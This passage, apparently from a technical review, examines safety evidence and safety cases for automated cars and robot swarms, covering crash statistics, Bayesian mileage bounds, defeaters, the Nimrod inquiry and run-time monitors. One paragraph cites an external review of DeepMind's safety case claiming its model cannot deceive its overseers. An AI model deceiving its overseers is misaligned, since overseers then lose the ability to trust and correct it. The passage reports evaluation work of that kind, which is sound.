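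The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so vehicle age explains little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

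Most other companies do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

### What happens to the bound when the software changes

The 3/n formula assumes that every mile is another trial of the same thing. In a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini states this condition as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's cars have not met it. The company pools data from all its software and hardware releases, has expanded into new areas, and has tuned its cars to drive more assertively. Other drivers may also have changed how they behave around the cars.

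Suppose a company has driven 270 million miles without a fatal crash, and made a major software change after the first 200 million. If all the miles count, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 3/270 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles. If only the last 70 million count, it is 3/70 million, or 4.3 per 100 million. The new software may be excellent, but the direct evidence for it supports only a limit nearly four times as high. To get back to the old limit, the company would need to drive another 200 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take about a year at Waymo's recent pace. At that pace, a company that made changes this large every six months would never reach the old limit.

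The new software could also have a clean record despite being less safe than the old. If it had a fatal crash every 50 million miles on average, it would have a 25% chance of completing 70 million miles without one.

Pooling miles from different software versions can also hide changes in common events. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 0.60 injury crashes per million miles over its first 200 million miles and 0.90 over the next 70 million, driven with new software. The rate is 50% higher with the new software, but the overall rate is 0.68, almost exactly Waymo's, so the fleet could truthfully report 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

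For common events, comparing successive periods can show whether a good early record is hiding worse recent driving. Waymo had recorded 0.71 injury crashes per million miles by December 2025. Subtracting its totals at that date from its June 2026 totals gives about 61 injury crashes in the most recent 100 million miles, or 0.61 per million. This figure is approximate, because Waymo added Atlanta to its results between the two dates and may have revised earlier cases, but it suggests that recent driving has not been worse.

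Adaptation makes it harder to decide which miles are relevant. Analysts can divide the record at the date of a software release, but if drivers gradually learn to cut in closer, there is no clear date at which to divide it. Even the 70 million miles after the update may include months when people still treated the cars as they had treated the old version.

### Carrying evidence across versions

Discarding all the old miles seems wasteful if the new software is mostly the same. Bayesian methods offer a compromise by starting from a belief, expressed as probabilities, and updating it with evidence. Normally the analyst must first state how likely every possible crash rate is. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those guesses.

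Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only beliefs that engineers can defend. In their example, engineers are 90% confident before road testing that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because they have thoroughly verified a simple backup system that can always stop the car. The method uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with that belief gives the least confidence in the car. Here, the worst case is that a car that misses the target is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because testing would take longest to expose such a car.

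Engineers who are 90% confident that the car is as good as intended put the odds at 9 to 1, and they need odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(n / 93 million), because a car as dangerous as a human driver is less likely to have such a record as the miles add up. These engineers need to multiply their odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Engineers who start with only 10% confidence need to multiply their odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

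To use evidence from the old version for a new one, the engineers must also state how confident they are that the new version is no more dangerous. The middle column below gives Zhao and colleagues' results when the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The last column applies their formula, with the same 90% belief about the old version, to the hypothetical company with 200 million miles on the old version and 70 million on the new one.

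| Prior confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed after 69 million old ones | Confidence that the hypothetical company's new version is at least as safe as people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 99.4% |
| 99% | 19 million | 98.9% |
| 80% | 170 million | 87.3% |

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the new version needs 19 million miles if there is a 1% doubt that it is as good as the old one. With a 20% doubt, it needs more than twice as many miles as the old version did, despite the old version's clean record. This is because the engineers no longer claim 90% confidence that the new version itself meets the target. They believe only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

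Under an 80% belief, the number of miles the new version must drive falls at first as the old version's record grows, but later rises. It rises because an old version that drives an enormous distance without a death must be extremely safe, which makes it more plausible that the new one is worse.

A single death sharply raises the mileage needed. With the same 90% starting belief, Zhao and colleagues find that a car with one fatal event needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 0.41 fatal events per 100 million miles. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The difference arises because a death would be very unlikely if the car were 100 times safer than people, so one death is strong evidence that the car missed that target.

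*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that a Bayesian approach alone does not justify less real-world driving, and warns that even small software changes can shift behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. The first point seems right, because the reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes entirely from the engineers' 90% belief and is only as reliable as the verification behind it. The method does at least make that assumption explicit, whereas a company that simply adds old and new miles together is assuming with 100% confidence that the update did no harm.

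Adaptation makes it harder to justify confidence that a software update is no worse than the version it replaces. Simulations that replay recorded traffic may show that the new software avoids more crashes when everyone else behaves as before, but it must also be no worse after drivers, pedestrians and passengers respond to it. If an update makes the car drive more smoothly and people then follow it more closely, engineers could misjudge the risk even if they are right about the software.

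A change of surroundings raises the same problem even if the software stays fixed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a hypothetical car that has driven in winter and is now being assessed for summer. Adverse situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, its method gives 84.4% confidence that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Winter driving beyond that makes almost no difference, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

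Staged release is one way to gather new evidence without exposing many people to risk at once. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work by Bishop and colleagues in which a company limits driving at first and expands it as the record of safe operation grows. At each stage, the company has to show only that the next limited period is likely to be free of failures, which takes far fewer miles than proving a very low failure rate for the whole life of the fleet.

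### Checking totals for transferred risk

Even a perfectly measured total can fall while risk moves from one group to another, as in Koopman and Widen's example of a car that kills fewer occupants but more pedestrians. To detect this risk migration, analysts have to break the record down by group. Waymo's injury crashes to June 2026 can be broken down this way.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
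|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes became rarer per mile with Waymo's cars, but other types fell further. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with only a sixth of human drivers'. Risk has migrated to a group only if that group's own crash rate has risen, so the larger share does not show that the cars shifted risk to the drivers behind them.

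Jang compared each crash type's share of all crashes because this requires no mileage data, so every company could be included. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path had less than half the share they have among human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes were also underrepresented. These patterns are consistent with Waymo's figures, but shares alone cannot show whether any type of crash had become more common.

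Crash rates for smaller groups of crashes take more driving to estimate reliably. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, but its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. The cyclist figure came from three crashes, and the data were compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's later and larger record, with nine cyclist injury crashes where 65 would be expected, makes a transfer of risk to cyclists very unlikely. The IIHS finding that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often is also uncertain, with a range from 65% less often to 3% more often.

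The same difficulty would affect a company checking an update. Suppose it records the following injury crashes in equal distances before and after:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles | 60 | 35 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 70 | 53 |

The total has fallen by 24%, but pedestrian crashes have nearly doubled. If the update had no effect on pedestrian crashes, chance would produce a rise at least this large about 9% of the time, so an analyst using the usual 5% standard would report no significant change. With twice the mileage and the same crash rates, that probability would be about 2%. Companies should therefore check how large a rise is consistent with the data for each group, not only whether the change is significant. They should also choose the groups in advance, because someone who checks 20 groups will probably find an apparently significant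 change in at least one even if nothing has happened.

Records can hide a shift in risk if they do not distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. If an update replaced two errors of each kind with four missed hazards, a log that recorded only "failure" would show four both before and after. Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to be cautious.

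The classification may be biased, because the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to read them. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the contact data to decide who hit whom. In the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human-driven cars struck and were struck equally often. Teoh and colleagues also relied on the descriptions to determine who hit whom, but had three people read them.

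Results in different cities can move in opposite directions too. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's overall rate of crashes with an airbag deployment barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29 per million miles. In Los Angeles it rose from 0.21 to 0.28, which implies about 11 such crashes in the latest 29 million miles after eight in the first 38 million. In Austin it fell from 0.37 to 0.24. The crash counts are small enough that chance could explain these changes, and both cities' rates remain far below their human benchmarks. But the rise in Los Angeles would be worth watching, and the overall rate doesn't show it.

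Some transferred risk would not appear in any of these breakdowns. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, to match the way police records count vehicles. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two other cars collide behind it without touching it, Waymo's crash rate does not change. The collision may enter the human benchmark and make Waymo look better. An ambulance delayed by a stationary robotaxi does not count as a crash either. To find such effects, researchers would have to compare all crashes and emergency response times on streets with many robotaxis with those on similar streets with few.

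More traffic could also offset part of the benefit. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, so the total would rise if fewer than about 18% of Waymo's miles replaced miles that people would otherwise have driven. Trips by passengers who would have walked or taken the bus don't count towards that share, and neither do the miles a car drives empty between passengers. Waymo argues that it could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising overall traffic by more than 80%, but this is the wrong calculation, because the result depends on how many of its miles replace human driving.

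## Building a safety argument for emergent behaviour

A company has to decide whether to release an automated car, or an update to one, before it has enough driving data to establish whether the release is safe. Companies usually justify this decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include miles already driven, tests, simulations and analysis of the design. The safety case also has to explain why this evidence supports the conclusion.

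*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the use of safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, aviation, medicine and the car industry have since adopted them.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Hawkins uses the example of an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The safety case first defines "routine use" as use according to the treatment guidelines, and "adequately safe" as every hazard being as low as reasonably practicable. It then divides the claim by hazard (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection) and keeps dividing until evidence can support each part directly.

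A defeater is a specific reason a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. The table applies them to one hypothetical branch of the pump's safety case.

| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump does not cause dangerously low blood sugar |
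| Evidence | In laboratory tests, the pump delivered the dose that the testers had set |
| Argument | A pump that delivers the right dose will not lower blood sugar too far |
| Assumption | Patients check their blood sugar and adjust the dose |
| Rebutting defeater (the claim is false) | A patient using the pump correctly collapsed from low blood sugar |
| Undermining defeater (the evidence is unreliable) | The flow meter in the laboratory was faulty |
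| Undercutting defeater (the evidence is sound but does not establish the claim) | Patients who trust the pump stop checking their blood sugar |

Behaviour adaptation is usually an undercutting defeater in a safety case. For example, a pump's laboratory results remain correct, but they no longer show that the pump is safe, because patients' behaviour has changed. Rechecking the tests alone will not reveal this problem.

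### Why meeting the specification is not enough

In conventional development, engineers write requirements, design and build a product, then test it against the requirements. This works if the requirements cover every dangerous behaviour. The 20 imaginary robots that all end up at one charging station would pass any test of whether each robot follows its program, because no requirement covers gathering.

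More rigorous checking does not help with unforeseen behaviour. Model checking, for example, explores every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach and reports whether any of them violates a given property, but somebody has to state that property first. As Vassev and Hinchey write in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, "Unforeseen behavior cannot be model-checked." Burton and McDermid argue that a safety argument can also become invalid as the system, its surroundings and society's expectations change.

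A partial solution is to specify outcomes instead of behaviours. Developers need not predict how robots will gather in order to require that they never block a fire exit, just as Cruise's engineers did not need to foresee the Nissan's involvement in order to require that a car never move with a person underneath it. Such requirements cover every route to a known harm, including unforeseen ones, but not harms nobody has thought of.

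### From AMLAS to AERoS

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to robot swarms. Its process adapts AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for software that learns from examples. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS at the University of York and describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The method runs alongside development and supplies templates for the argument, but it requires a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which uses it for a single component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports 34 evidence documents.

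AERoS keeps the six stages of AMLAS but attributes complexity to interaction between robots rather than to learning. Its running example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Adaptation for swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the surroundings, the robots and the intended group behaviour | Safety requirements for the swarm | Hazards belong to the whole swarm, such as a blocked exit |
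| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements from stage 1 | Measurable requirements, checked by review and simulation | Four types: performance, adaptability, human safety and environment |
| 3. Data | Requirements from stage 2 | Data requirements, test environments and measures of success | Each robot knows only what it senses or hears from robots nearby |
| 4. Modelling the emergent behaviour | Test environments, measures, and safety and data requirements | A program for the individual robots, a log of design decisions and test results | Designers may write the program by hand, copy nature or let a computer evolve it |
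| 5. Verification | The program, the safety requirements and test scenarios | A log of which requirements the swarm meets | The method depends on the requirement, such as physical tests for motor faults and mathematical models for robots that stop moving |
| 6. Deployment | The verified program and the descriptions from stage 1 | A log of expected differences between tests and reality, and results from the real setting | Testers must be able to shut down the whole swarm at once |

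Each stage also produces a piece of the argument, and together the pieces form the safety case. If engineers find a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

The second stage differs most from AMLAS. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS safety requirements always concern the performance and robustness of the learned model. AERoS adds requirements that make sense only for a group. For instance, fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time, and fewer than five may ask a trained worker for help at once. A limit on simultaneous requests would have forced Waymo's engineers to consider what happens when hundreds of cars ask for confirmation together. The difficult part is deciding what the fifth robot should do instead, which the requirement does not settle.

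AERoS also sets separate limits for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst acceptable case, because some robots in a large swarm will nearly always be faulty. However, a precise limit can still be impossible to test. In one example, the swarm must have fewer than one high-speed collision a day, and collisions must rise by less than 0.1% if communication fails in a tenth of the robots. That increase is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days, which no practical test could detect.

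### Four views of a robot cloakroom

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested part of the cloakroom with five real robots. The robots searched an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers (platforms that hold people's belongings) and took them to a delivery area along one wall. A fire exit in the opposite corner had a red zone that no robot was allowed to enter. At most one robot at a time was allowed in the amber zone around it.

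The researchers examined the same task in four ways:

- A simple simulation left out most of the physics. They ran it 1,000 times.
- A detailed simulation included friction, collisions and sensor noise, and used the same code as the real robots. They ran it 10 times.
- A mathematical model tracked how many robots were searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding obstacles. They checked about 55 properties of it with a model checker.
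- The real robots did the task five times while cameras on the outside recorded their positions.

Each run lasted 200 seconds. All four methods showed robots entering the red zone, and the model checker produced a sequence of events in which this happened after 11 seconds. The methods gave different results for how much time robots spent there.

| Average time per 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
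|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

In the mathematical model based on the simple simulation, a robot was in the red zone for only 14 of 200 one-second steps. The estimates rose as the tests became more realistic, so a developer who relied on the simple simulation would have underestimated the problem about fivefold.

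The amber figures are less reliable. Abeywickrama and colleagues say they counted a robot in the red zone as being in the amber zone too, so the amber zone should have been occupied for at least as long as the red. In the detailed simulation, however, the two amber figures total 42 seconds, compared with 46 for the red zone. The researchers may have counted differently in the simulation and in the arena. The cameras also lost sight of robots underneath carriers, once for 22.8 seconds.

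Agreement between the methods is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. The mathematical model used numbers from the two simulations, so it was bound to reproduce much of what they showed. The model checking was exhaustive, but it covered only a model built from averaged simulation data.

Several methods can also agree much more easily that a system is unsafe than that it is safe, because one violation is enough to show that it is unsafe. If the real robots had never entered the red zone in their 1,000 seconds of testing, the 3/n rule would have shown only that they enter it less often than about once every five and a half minutes.

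The blocked exit is a weak example of emergent behaviour. The robots wandered at random and had no information about the exit, so even a single robot would have strayed into it eventually. The red zone covers 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were spread evenly at random, at least one would be there 46% of the time, or for about 91 of 200 seconds. This crude estimate is closer to the real result than the detailed simulation is, though it is somewhat too high, probably in part because the robots started on the other side of the arena.

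Another finding depends on how the robots interact. In the simple simulation, they spent more time avoiding obstacles, including one another, than searching for carriers or moving them. In the worst case, the whole swarm could be constantly busy and get nothing done. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to give the avoidance manoeuvres random time limits, which would also have freed the two identical cars on a narrow street. For the exit, they suggest using a radio beacon to signal robots to keep away. They had not yet tested either change.

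### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

AERoS sets out what evidence engineers should collect. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a framework of the same name for safety cases and similar arguments, which addresses whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Engineers using it aim to make each step of the argument deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true.

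The argument "we have dealt with hazards A, B and C, so the system is safe" is not deductive, because there may be a hazard D. It becomes deductive if engineers add the claim that A, B and C are the only hazards, but this claim needs its own evidence. If they don't have that evidence yet, they can insert a placeholder to mark the gap. For emergent behaviour, the claim that the list is complete is nearly always the weakest in the safety case. Assurance 2.0 makes this gap explicit, but it cannot identify the missing hazards.

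Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is:

weight = (p − q) / (p + q)

Here p is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and q is the probability if the claim is false. Suppose a safe system would pass a test 95% of the time. A pass has a weight of only 0.03 if an unsafe system would pass 90% of the time, but 0.81 if an unsafe system would pass 10% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities, but asking how an unsafe system would have performed is useful even without numbers.

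Engineers then search for defeaters as systematically as they would search for hazards. They can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt. The safety case is complete when somebody has examined and deliberately accepted every remaining doubt, and no credible one would change the decision. Nobody can list the doubts they have not thought of, so in practice reviewers have to judge whether the search was thorough enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set the thresholds.

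Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for that judgement. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. A team could improve its score by listing and resolving trivial defeaters, and even a score of 19 out of 20 does not justify confidence if the unresolved defeater invalidates the safety argument.

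A long argument also warrants less confidence than its individual claims suggest. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims and engineers are 99% confident in each, they should be only 82% confident in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that 12 more elaborate ways to calculate confidence could all give implausible results.

### Releasing a system before the evidence is complete

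Some doubts about a system can be resolved only by putting it into use. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose conditions for doing this responsibly. They start from "positive risk balance", which means that automated cars cause less harm than human drivers. A company cannot confirm this before release, so Koopman and Wagner would accept a reasonable expectation of it, based on practicable testing, if the company also has sound engineering, learns from operation and has a strong safety culture. They call this combination "positive trust balance".

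Each part of the safety argument makes up for a weakness in another. Testing, for example, misses rare events. Suppose there are ten kinds of fatal situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles on average. A company that has recorded 100 million miles of traffic will probably have missed about four of them. Together, those four cause a death every 25 million miles on average, several times the rate for human drivers. A road test of 10 million miles would probably encounter none of them.

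Engineering rigour reduces the number of such gaps by ruling out known mistakes, such as training software on the data meant for testing it. Feedback finds some of the remaining gaps through near misses, which are usually much more common than crashes. Koopman and Wagner want companies to track measurements tied to specific claims in the safety case and to respond to every incident without waiting for a trend in deaths. Safety culture determines whether anybody acts on the results. Uber, for example, filmed its test drivers but seldom looked at the recordings.

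Feedback from use can reveal behaviour adaptation that testing before release cannot. People cannot adapt to a product they don't have yet, and a simulator session cannot show what they will do after a year. Some version of Koopman and Wagner's approach therefore seems unavoidable.

A promise to monitor a system after release can become an excuse for releasing it early. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that standards can be low at first because updates will fix the problems. A commitment to monitor is hard to check in advance, and if the company breaks it, pedestrians who never agreed to the experiment bear part of the risk. A reviewer could at least ask how quickly the company has acted on near misses in the past, because that record, unlike a promise, is evidence of how it will act.

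### A worked example for lane keeping

Consider a hypothetical lane-keeping system that steers on motorways while the driver controls the speed, watches the road and remains responsible. Its makers might claim:

*On motorways with visible lane markings, drivers who have the system are in no more injury crashes per kilometre than they would be without it.*

The simplest safety argument is that the system keeps the car in its lane more reliably than people do, that drivers correct it when it makes a mistake, and that they use it only where it works. Track tests can support the first claim, but the other two depend on how drivers behave. Each of the three main adaptation defeaters challenges the argument at a different point.

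| Defeater | What it attacks | Evidence that would answer it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers speed up | The step from better lane keeping to fewer injuries | Speeds over several months, with the system available only on randomly chosen days | Lane keeping at a fixed test speed |
| Drivers stop watching | The assumption that they will correct mistakes | Reactions to staged, harmless steering errors after months of use | A falling number of serious attention warnings |
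| Drivers use it outside its operational design domain | The assumption that real conditions match the tests | Records of where and in what weather people switch it on, or a design that prevents them from doing so | A warning in the manual |

The last column shows why it matters how an unsafe system would have performed. A test at a fixed speed gives the same result whether or not drivers would speed up, so it carries no weight against this defeater. The Delft drivers' extra speed would add about 15% to the energy of a crash. Guidance that fades out at high speed partly addresses the defeater, but so far only in short simulator sessions.

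A falling count of attention warnings can also mislead, since drivers may have learned how to avoid triggering them, as they did in the Tesla study. The safety argument needs evidence that drivers correct the system's errors in time, which staged errors can provide. If 60 experienced users all correct a staged drift in time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share who would fail is about 3/60, or 5%.

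This may still not be enough. If the system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 hours and drivers miss 5% of these mistakes, one goes uncorrected every 20,000 hours, or every 2 million kilometres at 100 km/h. The makers would have to show that this rate is low enough, make the steering more reliable or test more drivers. Testing 300 drivers with no failures would lower the limit to 1%.

The makers cannot dismiss the third defeater as the drivers' own fault, because ISO 21448 requires developers to address hazards caused by foreseeable misuse. Blocking the system outside its domain is better than recording misuse, provided the car can recognise the domain's boundary. It can easily recognise the type of road, but worn lane markings and glare are harder to detect.

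Answering one defeater can create another. If the guidance fades at high speed, a driver who has been paying little attention may lose that guidance just when accelerating to overtake. The makers would have to test how the revised design affects drivers' attention as well as their speed.

The wording of the main claim also determines which harms count. If the claim covers only the people who have the system, a safety case can be sound and still miss risk migration. The claim could still hold if a driver who had got used to the system later hired a car without it, drifted out of the lane and crashed. It could also hold if crashes rose among other drivers who copied a shorter following distance.

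### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product, so it may look for evidence that the product is safe and neglect evidence that it is not. Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases for this confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases but consider this one credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and may be impossible, to produce.

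The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, probably during mid-air refuelling. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

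The inquiry's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at each of the three organisations involved:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that destroyed XV230, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.
- The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft did not read the reports carefully and later classed the fatal hazard as "tolerable".
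- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of the reports.

All this rested on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This belief has an undercutting defeater, which is that much of the 30-year record predates changes to the aircraft and its use. BAE's predecessor fitted the permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling only in about 1989, and the air force used the aircraft much more heavily from the late 1990s. There was also a clear warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod while the safety case was still in preparation.

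Independent challenge achieves little unless the reviewers read the documents and have a reason to look for faults. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but it apparently lacked such a reason. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a second team write a "countercase", an argument that the system is *unsafe*. This team has a motive to look for faults because it succeeds by finding one strong defeater. Hawkins proposes that engineers look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument, before an outside review, because objections are easier to act on while the design can still change.

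Reviewers also need a way to express partial agreement. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of DeepMind's argument that its model lacked the ability to deceive its overseers. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for narrow claims about the model's behaviour in the tests, but only weak support for the broader claims about its abilities, which the safety case needed.

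Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. The inquiry recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. Hardly any of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. Giving operators this role is particularly relevant to adaptation, because they know which shortcuts they take and which alarms they ignore. But they may have stopped noticing those habits, so they cannot replace outside reviewers.

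Leveson also makes the broader charge that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson quotes this statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a review of Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). The comparison proves little by itself, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation. Governments also often introduced safety cases in response to disasters, so dangerous industries are more likely to have them.

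### What the methods have not shown at scale

AERoS has not yet had a complete trial. Abeywickrama and colleagues list a worked example of the entire process as future work, and their simulation reproduced a laboratory four metres square, not an event with 10,000 guests. Five robots are also too few to test some requirements. Each robot is 20% of the swarm, so a rule that fewer than 10% may stand still means that no robot may stand still. The robots also did not learn, and nobody measured how guests would adapt to them, for instance by stepping in front of a robot to make it stop.

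The same gap between demonstration and use exists elsewhere. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several case studies and lists their unsolved problems, including moving from benchmark settings to factories and coping with homes that change. When Bloomfield and Rushby published Assurance 2.0, they had used ideas from it in training courses and research projects but had not yet evaluated countercases in practice.

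Frequent updates could be the hardest test of a safety argument. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that engineers maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with many errors. If a car had 20 learned components and each needed the 34 documents of AMLAS, engineers would have to decide after every update which of 680 documents were still valid. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that software written with AI's help may change too fast for people to keep up. Drivers also adapt their behaviour, so a document about them can become outdated even if the car is not updated.

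The publications that introduced AERoS, Assurance 2.0 and positive trust balance do not show that systems developed with these methods have fewer accidents. Accidents are so rare that a direct comparison would take years. A quicker test would be to hide known flaws in a design, including some caused by adaptation, have several teams apply the methods to it, and count how many flaws they find with each.

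## Limiting behaviour during operation and detecting drift

Some assumptions in a safety case will be wrong, and others will become wrong after release. Engineers can reduce the harm by setting limits that the system cannot cross during operation, whatever its more complex software outputs. They can also measure whether the assumptions still hold, and correct the system when any do not.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

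A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks a system's behaviour during operation and can override it. Halasz and Buhnova, in *Rethinking Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems*, describe a common version called the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller handles normal operation, a baseline controller handles only critical situations, and a decision module switches between them. In a car, the advanced controller might be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, while the baseline controller only brakes the car within its lane. Engineers can concentrate on verifying the baseline controller and the decision module, which are simpler.

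Suppose the monitor enforces a minimum distance to the car in front. If both cars are travelling at the same speed and the one in front brakes as hard as it can, the automated car needs this gap to avoid hitting it:

gap = speed × reaction time + own braking distance − braking distance of the car in front

If the advanced controller chooses an action that would bring the automated car closer than the minimum gap to the car in front, the monitor brakes instead. This gap depends on each car's braking distance, which is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the automated car reacts in 0.5 seconds, it travels 15 metres before it brakes. If it can always brake at 6 m/s², it needs another 75 metres to stop. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 56 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 15 + 75 − 56, or 34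 metres.

This limit does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so it still holds after most software updates. Keeping to it, however, depends on other drivers. When someone cuts in, the gap falls below 34 metres. Braking hard each time would endanger whoever is behind, so suppose the car drops back at 2 metres per second. If drivers usually leave 22 metres when they cut in, the car spends 6 seconds without a guaranteed stopping distance before it restores the full gap. If they start leaving only 10 metres, it spends 12 seconds.

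The fallback also relies on the driver behind. By the same formula, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs a gap of 45 + 64 − 75 = 34 metres to avoid hitting the automated car when it brakes at 6 m/s². If drivers kept 40 metres behind the car when engineers tested it, but now keep 30 because it drives so steadily, emergency braking would cause a rear-end crash even though every component works as the engineers verified.

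More cautious assumptions only partly solve the problem. If the engineers assume the car in front may brake at 10 m/s², the minimum gap rises to 45 metres, and other drivers may cut in more often as a result.

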